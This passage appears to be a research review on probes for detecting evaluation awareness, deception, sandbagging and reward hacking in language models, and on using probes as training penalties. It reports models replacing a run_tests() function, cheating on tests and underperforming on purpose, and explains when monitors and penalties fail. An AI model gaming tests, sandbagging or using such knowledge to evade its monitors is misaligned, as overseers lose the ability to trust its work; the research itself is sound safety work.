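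They then read the new model's activations at 11 positions, all before the symbol appeared. The probes worked best at the last token before the model began its reasoning. The table shows the AUROCs at that token for the 16 written pairs and for the best probe, a difference of means computed from the reasoning passages.

| Test data | 16 written pairs | Reasoning passages |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
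| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain prompts with added hints that the model is being evaluated. The four contrastive directions, which separate descriptions of tests from descriptions of ordinary use, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, so they didn't reliably detect when this model recognised a test.

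The best median, 0.661, overstates how well that probe works, because the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.527. Donnelly and colleagues also tested 12 neutral directions as a control. They took the 95th percentile of the controls' AUROCs at this position for each dataset, and the median over the four datasets was 0.692. Overall, then, the best probe did no better than a neutral direction that scored high by chance. Its result on WildChat is more promising, but a detector that works on only some kinds of prompt would be hard to rely on.

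Two methods without a fitted linear probe were also unreliable. One estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, and its best version had a median of 0.717. The other uses a second copy of the model, trained to answer questions about activations, and reached 0.632.

The direction from the 16 pairs was poor at detection, but adding it to the activations raised the share of HarmBench answers with the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.2%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* similarly reports that steering with its directions made some models mention tests more often, although the directions' scores hardly predicted when the models would mention tests without steering. Successful steering therefore isn't evidence that a direction can detect whether a model recognises a test.

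The failures might also come from how the researchers built the model. Its training could have moved or weakened the features the probes had learned to detect in the original model, especially because that training suppressed reasoning about tests. A model that stopped mentioning tests for other reasons might keep those features.

The symbol may not track recognition precisely either. In the edited transcripts, every example with the symbol came from a benchmark and every example without it came from WildChat, so the model could have learned to add it to questions in benchmark format. This would explain why the symbol appeared on almost all multiple-choice questions but few harmful requests. But format can't be the whole explanation, because telling the model it wasn't being evaluated almost eliminated the symbol, even though the questions stayed the same.

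A missing symbol is especially hard to interpret. Even when the prompt said that an evaluation was under way, the symbol was missing from 38% of WildChat answers and 94% of AgentHarm attempts. As with the mislabelled hints, labelling errors caused by missing symbols limit the AUROC that any probe can reach. If the model had recognised a test in half of the cases without the symbol, even a perfect probe for recognition would have an AUROC of only 0.75.

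## Training on substitute data when real cases are rare

A model may hardly ever use a loophole before training has rewarded it for doing so. If it uses the loophole in 0.09% of its answers, researchers have to generate about 556,000 answers to collect 500 positive examples. Even at the rate Jiang and colleagues found in their stricter setting, 37 shortcuts in 4,000 attempts, researchers would need about 54,000 answers.

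Labelling so many answers is also hard. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers would add about 5,600 false positives to the 500 real cases.

Because real cases are rare, researchers often train probes on substitutes. They tell a model to misbehave, have it play a character who lies, use answers another model wrote, or collect examples of a related behaviour. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from probes for deception, including sandbagging, where a model games a test to get a low score rather than a high one.

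In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with editable tests, attempts from prompts that encouraged shortcuts were a good substitute for attempts without encouragement. But the model, the task and the kinds of cheating stayed the same, whereas deception probes usually have to work across larger changes.

### Instructed dishonesty and role-play

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a set of deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. Each training pair contains the same true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", after two different instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive person. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply, rather than having the model generate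 it, and fit a logistic regression that predicts from each token's activation which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens, so the training text mostly comes before the point where it becomes clear whether the statement is true. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a training set of 306 such pairs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained another probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to be honest or to deceive someone. They tested their probes on more realistic behaviour, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. Natarajan and colleagues report that a probe trained on simple facts achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests. However, the probe sometimes flagged honest replies, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

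The labels in the instruction pairs record what the model was told to do, not whether it lied. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The models gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive. In the model with 4 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for actual lies and 0.999 for correct answers that followed an instruction to lie. The probe may have detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but a probe that detected only the instruction would do equally well.

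### When obedience predicts the label

The statements in the instruction pairs are all true, so a model that makes one after being told to be deceptive is disobeying. A probe could therefore learn to treat disobedience as a sign of deception. Natarajan and colleagues give an example that fits this explanation. The model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer about known software problems.

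von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this more directly on Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected its false answers. They also collected its true answers to the same questions as an ordinary assistant. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. They then put both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test of obedience, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer used them. The table shows the AUROC for separating true answers from false ones.

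| Probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

For the new probe, they added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. They included both answers to each question and labelled each answer as true or false. Following the instruction meant answering falsely in these examples and truthfully in the others, so whether an answer followed instructions no longer predicted its label as well.

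The perfect score on the obedience test is expected, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove that confound. The result with the same character prompt is more convincing, since the training data contained no such characters. But other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

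### Near-perfect scores within one dataset

Prompted sandbagging is easy to detect when the training and test examples come from the same source. A researcher tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with 32 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might say that the model's deployment depended on not appearing too capable, then ask for 15 × 23, while the other asked the same question out of curiosity. Logistic regression probes on the last token of the prompt had cross-validated accuracies of 90% to 96%.

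These labels also come from the prompt, and the probes are applied to it before the model answers, so neither shows whether the model underperformed. In a separate check, the probes for two of the models raised false alarms on 22% and 25% of the honest prompts. They made errors on prompts that contained the word "sandbag", which suggests that they partly detected vocabulary.

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher fed sandbagging responses released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a new probe on each model's activations. Every probe had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 on held-out responses from the same dataset.

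A later check found a possible reason. Most of the sandbagging responses were to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, while most of the honest ones were to questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Classifying the responses only by which test the question came from gave an AUROC of 0.946. A probe could therefore do almost as well by detecting the topic rather than sandbagging.

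### Why an AUROC can fall far below 0.5

The same researcher also trained probes on role-play responses and tested them on sandbagging. The AUROC was 0.157 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.186 and 0.273 in the other four models. With 420 sandbagging and 512 honest responses, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so all five results are far below the 0.5 expected by chance. The probes separate the two groups, but they usually score honest responses higher than sandbagging ones. Reversing the sign of every score would turn 0.157 into 0.843.

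A small example shows how a probe can detect deception and still rank the cases backwards. Let t be 1 for a deceptive response and 0 for an honest one, and let f be 1 if the response has some unrelated feature, such as an informal style. Suppose all the deceptive role-play responses have this feature and none of the honest ones do. Training might then give the score

score = t + 2f

On the role-play data, deceptive responses score 3 and honest ones score 0. If the feature instead occurs only in the honest responses of the sandbagging data, deceptive responses there score 1 and honest ones score 2. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0, although deception still adds 1 to the score.

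We need labelled examples of the new behaviour to know that a probe's scores need reversing, but a few may be enough. With ten sandbagging and ten honest responses, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.13, so an AUROC of 0.157 would be about 2.6 standard deviations below chance. A handful of real cases can therefore help test a probe even when there are too few to train one. But they wouldn't show what the reversed score detects. If it detects the topic, it will fail on new questions that are all about one subject.

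The cause of the reversal is uncertain. Even an arbitrary direction can have an AUROC far from 0.5 when two groups differ this strongly, as the random directions did in Anthropic's sleeper agent. Five independent, arbitrary directions would all have AUROCs on the same side of 0.5 about once in 16 tries, so the agreement between the models is only modest evidence of a common cause.

In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, the researcher tested whether response format mattered. They replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence stating the selected answer, and compared probes that averaged over different tokens.

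| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence raised one AUROC and lowered the other, so the choice of tokens strongly affected the result. The experiment doesn't show that format caused the reversal, because the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning and the researcher trained a separate probe for each choice of tokens. The experiment also tested only one fixed sentence and one model.

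Even with the same model and training data, the reversal doesn't always occur. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also reports training on the role-play data and testing on sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B, but with a different layer and fitting procedure. The AUROC was 0.606 instead of 0.157, which is better than chance but still too low for a useful monitor.

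### Answers written by another model

Llama-3.3-70B wrote the responses in these experiments, and the five small models only read them. Researchers call such data off-policy. It is convenient because one collection of cheating examples can be used for many models, but a model may not represent another model's cheating the way it represents its own. For example, a small model reading a deliberately wrong answer may not encode the right one. Its activations then can't contain the information that the answer is wrong, so a probe would have to rely on something else.

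Off-policy data can also introduce a confound. If the cheating examples come from another model and the honest ones from the monitored model, the cheating examples will usually be less likely under the monitored model, and a probe could learn to detect unlikely text. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether deception probes were sensitive to how likely the text was by giving the model examples that rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more likely than the right one. The AUROC for separating true answers from false ones was 0.720 for the role-play probe and 0.399 for the one trained on instruction pairs. Taking positive and negative examples from the same model helps to avoid the confound.

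But responses from the monitored model don't guarantee a good result. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on instruction pairs in Gemma 2 9B and tested them on the model's own responses, where the AUROC for sandbagging was only 0.518. Kirch and colleagues studied off-policy training data for eight behaviours and found that deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain changed. The subject and setting of the examples can therefore matter as well as their source.

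### Models trained to underperform

Researchers can also produce sandbagging through training instead of prompts. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The password let them check that a model still had the ability it was hiding. In the main exercise, a second team received five models, two of them sandbagging, and had to identify which ones.

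The second team trained probes on instructions to be honest or dishonest, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did. The probes gave clearly raised scores for one sandbagging model, Cedar, on many tasks. In later analysis, these scores were higher when Cedar was underperforming than when it received the password, even after accounting for whether its answers were correct. This is good evidence that a probe trained on instructed dishonesty can sometimes detect underperformance that comes from training.

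The probes missed the other sandbagging model, Oak, which underperformed on only one task. They also raised false alarms about harmless models. Some came from unusual habits of speech. Another arose because the team had set the normal score using a small set of conversations, and it disappeared with a larger, more varied set. The team didn't trust the probes enough to base its decisions on them. Without further training of the models, the team classified only one of the five correctly.

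After the exercise, the researchers trained probes on sandbagging. They told a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to underperform, and used its responses as the positive examples. These probes detected Cedar on some tasks but not others, and again failed to detect Oak. They were about as useful as the general deception probes, perhaps because prompted sandbagging differs too much from trained sandbagging. Two sandbagging models are too few to show which kind of training data is better in general.

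### Using more varied substitutes

Adding a second kind of substitute data may remove a confound in the first. In the example with the score t + 2f, the feature f correlates with deception in the role-play data and with honesty in the sandbagging data. In a training set with equal amounts of both, f would not predict the label, so the probe would have to rely on t.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as scientific facts or facts within a fictional story, usually worked on the other four. But their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match what the user believes. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. However, its training data included sycophantic lies, so the result doesn't show that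 a broad mixture works on a behaviour it leaves out.

They also found a measure that predicts transfer between two datasets. Let w₁ be the weights of the probe being transferred, w₂ the weights of a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ the covariance of the test activations:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The strong result makes sense because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If w₂ ranks the test cases almost perfectly, a probe whose scores closely follow those of w₂ should also rank them well. But computing the measure requires w₂, and therefore labelled examples of the new behaviour, so it helps to explain a failed transfer but can't predict one when those examples are missing.

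Varied training data can also help probes handle changes in style. Kumar had Gemma 3 models answer in eight styles, including slang and Shakespearean English. Probes trained only on ordinary answers fell to about chance in the largest model. With four of the styles added to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.983. But the labels still came from instructions to be honest or deceptive, so the new probe may only be better at detecting the instruction in different styles. Transfer to other datasets was much worse. In the largest model, a probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.222 on MASK, the honesty benchmark.

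A transfer test is weak if both datasets share a template. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history in a small Qwen model. All three datasets used the same format, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned that format instead of deception.

Another option is to match the substitute data to the behaviour the probe should detect. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the facts for 2.5%, so describing the behaviour well may be more useful than collecting more facts. Training with instructions about concealment raised the AUROC for sandbagging from 0.518 to 0.657, and training with instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on one part of MASK from 0.374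 to 0.697.

These gains are partly due to choosing the best probe on the test data, which requires labelled examples of the real behaviour. When the researchers chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time. They then tried matching the instructions to the behaviour in advance, using artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception. The matched probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16. Even with the gains on real data, the AUROC for sandbagging was well below what a reliable monitor needs.

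Meek and colleagues report that test-gaming directions derived from coding agents also reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks when used for steering. To limit side effects, they changed the activations only when the score along the direction passed a threshold. As with evaluation awareness, successful steering doesn't show that the direction can detect reward hacking in the new tasks.

### Shifts in a deployed system

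Changes in data also cause problems for probes in commercial products. Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Google's Gemini, and their findings informed the probes now used in its public versions. These probes detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not cheating by the model. The researchers had enough positive examples because cybersecurity experts could write and label them, but real prompts differed from the training data, especially in length.

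They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, some with about a million tokens. If 1,000 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt each score 5 points higher than the rest, the average over all tokens rises by less than 0.006 points.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
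| MultiMax, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A better way of combining the tokens solved most of the problem without long training examples. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Every probe except the linear one also passes the activations through a small neural network, so the improvement doesn't come only from how the probes combine tokens.

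Other changes were harder to handle. The probe that used ten-token averages missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. Sending uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model reduced the overall error further, though the estimates were imprecise. The study covers only what users write and leaves probes on the model's own output, where test-gaming would appear, to future work.

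## Using a probe as a penalty during training

Researchers can use a probe to change a model's behaviour by lowering the training reward for attempts that look like cheating to the probe. This is a harder test of the probe than scoring stored transcripts, because the model changes in response to the penalty and the probe must then judge attempts unlike those it was fitted to. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, so researchers have to measure the model's behaviour after training as well as the probe's accuracy before it.

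### How large the penalty must be

Jiang and colleagues subtract the probe's score from the reward:

reward = R − λψ

R is 1 if the attempt passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is the probe's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a perfect probe, the rewards are:

| λ | Cheat that passes (ψ = 1) | Honest failure (ψ = 0) | Honest pass (ψ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
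| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At λ = 0.5, a cheat still gets a higher reward than an honest failure, even when the probe fully detects it. GRPO makes this worse because it subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces an attempt. Suppose again that three of eight attempts cheat and pass while five honest ones fail. Without a penalty, each cheat has an advantage of 1.29. With λ = 0.5, all the rewards in the group halve, but so do the average and the standard deviation, so the advantage is still 1.29 and the penalty has no effect.

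At λ = 1, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. At λ = 2, each cheat has an advantage of −1.29 and each honest failure has an advantage of 0.77, so training makes cheating less likely. If one of the honest attempts had passed, λ = 1 would have been enough, because the cheats' rewards would then be below the group's average. A moderate penalty that works on problems the model sometimes solves can therefore fail on problems it never solves.

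Real probes don't give scores of exactly 0 and 1. If cheats score ψ₁ on average and honest failures ψ₀, cheating earns less than failing only when

λ(ψ₁ − ψ₀) > 1

In Jiang and colleagues' runs, which used a penalty weight of λ = 1, the activation probe gave passing cheats an average score of 0.89 and failed attempts 0.05. At those scores, λ would have had to exceed 1.19 for a passing cheat to earn less reward than a failed attempt. The self-report probe, which relies on an added question about honesty, gave averages of 0.67 and 0.13, so λ would have had to exceed 1.85.

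*Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that larger penalties suppressed hacking better. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, increasing the penalty lowered the hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems outside the training task and from 14% to 3% on another. The study detected hacks by comparing the files before and after the model's edits. A model can hack the training task only by changing a file, so this comparison catches every hack and a probe would add nothing.

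### A test function the model can replace

*Steering RL Training*, a 2025 post by Wong, Engels, Nanda and others, tested penalties on a hack that the model had to discover for itself. Qwen3-4B wrote programs for medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program, but not that the model could replace this function by defining its own. A program earned a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for using the right format.

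Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. During GRPO training, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of its answers to new problems, and in another 14% it wrote a correct program but replaced the test function anyway. Models trained with the loophole closed hacked in about 0% of their answers. The evaluation used other names for the test function, so the model can't just have memorised one name.

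One experiment compared two ways of using a monitor during training. The first is a penalty, corresponding to λ = 1, that subtracts 3 from the reward of every flagged answer, so a flagged hack gets the same 0.5 as an honest failure. The second discards flagged answers so that they don't contribute to the update.

When the monitor ran the original tests and made no errors, hacking stayed at about 0% with the penalty but rose to 0.9% with discarding. Correct programs that also replaced the test function didn't count as hacks, so they kept their full reward. These programs became more common with discarding, and this increase may have indirectly encouraged hacking. With both methods, the models became better at coding than models trained without the loophole. The researchers hadn't expected this and couldn't explain it.

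Their probe was a logistic regression on layer 34, chosen after they also tried difference-of-means probes. Because the original model almost never hacked, they took hacking answers from models that had learned to hack and ran the text through the original model to get activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out answers, and they set its threshold to flag 5% of honest answers.

With the probe as a penalty, none of the three runs ended in hacking, and no run produced more than three hacks during training. When the researchers instead discarded the answers that the same probe flagged, one of the three runs ended in hacking. They also simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by randomly reversing 10% of the correct labels. With this monitor as a penalty, final hacking averaged 15%, even though the monitor was more accurate than the probe, which was 80% accurate during training.

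The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of reward hacking, so that the penalty discourages the model before it finds a working hack, but they say this needs further work. The accuracy figures are also less surprising than they look, because nearly all the answers were honest. Each run produced about 51,000 answers, of which at most three were hacks, so an accuracy of 80% means that the probe flagged about 20% of the honest answers. That figure is almost no guide to how many hacks the probe would catch. A language-model judge had an accuracy of only about 50% but caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Using the judge as a penalty also gave some protection, though the model being trained learned less about coding.

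The probe's false alarms could have helped prevent hacking if they fell mostly on honest answers that resembled hacks, which would fit the researchers' explanation. Comparing the flagged honest answers with the unflagged ones would test whether they did.

Three runs per setting are also too few to show that the probe is better. The 15% average comes from a single run in which hacking rose sharply. If each run had a one-in-three chance of this, a set of three runs would avoid it about 30% of the time.

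### Why a 90% accurate monitor can fail

The run that failed shows how an imperfect monitor can make a penalty too small. It flags nine in ten hacks, which then earn 0.5, and the tenth earns 3.5. On average, a hack earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is more than the 0.5 reward for an honest failure, so training can still reinforce hacking. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would lower the average reward to −0.1, but each false alarm would then subtract more from the model's reward.

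In their 2026 follow-up, Wong and colleagues compare hacking with trying to solve the problem, which sometimes succeeds. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, a correct program earns 3.2 on average and an incorrect one 0.2. For a model that solves a share q of the problems, an honest attempt therefore earns

3.2q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 3q

They estimate a solve rate of about 35% around the time that hacking starts to increase rapidly, which gives an expected reward of 1.25 for trying to solve the problem, well above the 0.8 for hacking. By the same calculation, hacking has the higher expected reward once the solve rate is below 20%. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems, so the two strategies would have earned about the same reward early in training. This also helps explain why adding easier problems reduced hacking in the follow-up, with or without a monitor.

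The follow-up used ten runs per setting and 400 training steps, and its results were less favourable to probes. When Wong and colleagues used a probe as a penalty, most runs still ended in hacking, and the models were slightly worse at coding than before training. Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. This reverses the comparison in the 2025 post. The simulated monitors' errors are random, so they contain no pattern for the model to learn.

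The new probe also differed from the earlier one in that it included a small neural network and was trained on data from other tasks. Wong and colleagues then trained a probe on answers from three unmonitored runs in the same coding environment. A penalty based on this probe suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in new runs. The success of the 2025 probe may therefore have depended on training examples from the same environment. A developer could collect such examples by first letting a few runs learn to hack, but this works only for hacks that the developer can recognise and label.

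### Lowering rewards with the shortcut direction

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, adapted the run_tests() environment for Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. Their probe needs no labelled hacks, because it uses the shortcut direction they built from written sentence pairs. They compare each attempt's score s along this direction with the scores of other attempts in its group:

z = (s − average s) / (standard deviation of s)

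If the standard deviation is below 0.1, they use 0.1 instead. Only attempts with a positive z lose reward, and Wu and Tang tested two formulas for the loss, where r is the original reward and α the strength:

- additive: r′ = r − αz
- multiplicative: r′ = r·(1 − α·σ(z))

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. For a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1, the formulas give:

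| α | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.62 |

An honest failure that compiles earns 0.5, so in this example only the multiplicative formula with α = 2 makes the hack worth less than failing. The results follow the same order. With α = 2, the multiplicative formula lowered hacking much more than the additive one:

| Model | No intervention | Additive | Multiplicative |
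|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% |

With α = 1, the multiplicative formula left Phi-4-mini's hacking rate at 84.0%. Wu and Tang describe the method as a discount, but at α = 2 it makes every positive reward negative when z is positive, which is probably why α = 2 works so much better.

The models also kept more of their coding ability. When they couldn't replace the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of new problems after training with the multiplicative formula, compared with 1.2% after training without an intervention. For Llama, the figures were 5.1% and 1.9%. When the loophole was closed during training, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% and Llama solved 6.8%.

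Comparing attempts only within a group may limit how much the penalty can reduce hacking. If every attempt in a group hacks, those with below-average probe scores keep their full reward, and training reinforces them.

It isn't clear which activations produced the scores. Wu and Tang write that they read "the prompt's last-token hidden states" for each attempt. In these models, an activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so the activation at the end of the prompt is the same for every answer to that prompt. All attempts in a group would then have the same s, z would be 0, and neither formula would change any reward. Scores computed this way can't explain the large drop in hacking.

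The paper also reports that scores computed from each attempt's activations separate hacking from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions for verbosity, formality and code style. The scores must therefore have differed between attempts, and "prompt" may be a mistake for "prompt and answer". If the researchers used activations from the end of the answer, the scores could reflect the finished code, including the replaced test function. The description leaves unclear whether they used that token, another one or an average.

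Wu and Tang also didn't test a penalty based on a random direction, so some of the reduction could come from disturbing the rewards rather than from penalizing the shortcut direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an experiment with this control, in which the model can earn full reward by reading a prohibited file or by learning a regularity in the answers. It compares penalties based on a logistic probe, a difference of means and a random direction, and also includes runs that discard the attempts that read the file. After every ten updates, the researchers test the original probe and a refitted one on the same stored attempts. If only the refitted probe works, the information is still present but the original probe no longer detects it well.

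### Penalties from a probe trained on attempts

Jiang and colleagues tested penalties on Qwen3-8B, using read-only tests and the prompt that permitted cheating, so the model didn't have to discover the hack. They had trained their probes on examples of the same kind of cheating. At each of 120 steps, the model made eight attempts at one of 200 problems. Every 20 steps, they tested it on 60 other problems and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each passing program was a cheat.

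Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the passing programs were cheats, and only 5% to 8% of all attempts were honest passes. With λ at 2 or 10, cheats fell to 1% to 5% of passing programs, and honest passes rose to 27% to 32% of all attempts. The table compares the activation probes with self-report probes.

| Training problems | λ | Cheating among passes, activation probe | Cheating among passes, self-report | Honest passes, activation probe | Honest passes, self-report |
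|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 10 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| Correct tests | 2 | 3.0% | 15.5% | 31.5% | 29.2% |
| Some wrong tests | 10 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 29.5% | 28.5% |
| Some wrong tests | 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| Some wrong tests | 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |

The activation probe is MultiMax in the first three rows and a similar probe that learns how much weight to give each token in the last two. The self-report result at λ = 2 is uncertain, because an appendix gives 2.8% over four runs instead of 15.5% over eight.

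The total pass rate would have been misleading. With correct tests and no penalty, roughly 56% of attempts passed, compared with about 31% under the MultiMax penalty at λ = 10. Yet the penalized model produced more than three times as many honest passes. Not all of the programs that passed honestly were correct. Under the strong penalties, 16% to 18% of attempts were honest passes that also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty.

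The weak penalties failed much as expected from the arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues tested them only on training sets that included problems whose visible tests contained a wrong expected output. No honest program can pass those tests, so the model can only cheat or fail. At λ = 0.5, the activation probe gave cheats an average score of 0.88, so their average reward was still 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for failures.

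At λ = 0.5, the model cheated more under the activation-probe penalty than under the self-report penalty, even though the activation probe gave cheats higher scores (0.88 against 0.69) and therefore larger penalties. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. At λ = 1, the activation probe eventually worked. In six runs that continued to step 360, cheats made up 0.0% of passes over the last 100 steps, compared with 50.9% under the self-report penalty.

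### What longer training revealed about the labels

Strong penalties can also discourage honest work. An honest pass earns a reward of 1 − λψ, so at λ = 10 a probe score ψ above 0.1 makes the reward negative. Late in the first 120 steps, the original self-report probe gave honest passes an average score of about 0.2, a penalty of 1.99. The penalty from the corresponding activation probe was only 0.05.

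Jiang and colleagues continued some of the runs with correct tests and λ = 10. The table shows honest passes as a share of all attempts and, in brackets, cheating passes as a share of all passes.

| Penalty | Steps 20–120 | Steps 140–240 | Steps 260–360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax, completed labels | 30.8% (1.5%) | 24.5% (0.5%) | 19.9% (0.8%) |
| Self-report, original labels | 26.7% (3.8%) | 17.4% (1.6%) | 6.2% (0.6%) |
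| Self-report, completed labels | 32.8% (3.9%) | 29.3% (1.1%) | 26.2% (0.5%) |

Under the original self-report penalty, the model almost stopped cheating, but mainly because it stopped writing programs. A researcher who measured only cheating would have mistaken this for success. In ten runs, the share of attempts with an empty program rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360.

The original labels had missed thousands of attempted shortcuts. A self-report probe refitted to the completed labels didn't cause the same collapse. In the longest runs, it kept somewhat more honest passes than MultiMax, though the difference could be due to chance. The original probe had ranked stored transcripts well, with an AUROC of 0.985, so that test did little to predict the probe's effect as a penalty.

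Honest passes also declined under MultiMax, from 30.8% to 19.9%. Part of this decline could be due to which runs continued, since the three columns include 16, 12 and 9 runs. The probe still detected cheating well. On the model's own passing attempts, its AUROC was 0.95 late in the first 120 steps, 0.89 in the next 120 and 0.98 in the last 120. By contrast, the AUROC of a penalty based on word counts fell to 0.14 by step 240, and 46% of the passing attempts in that stretch of training were cheats.
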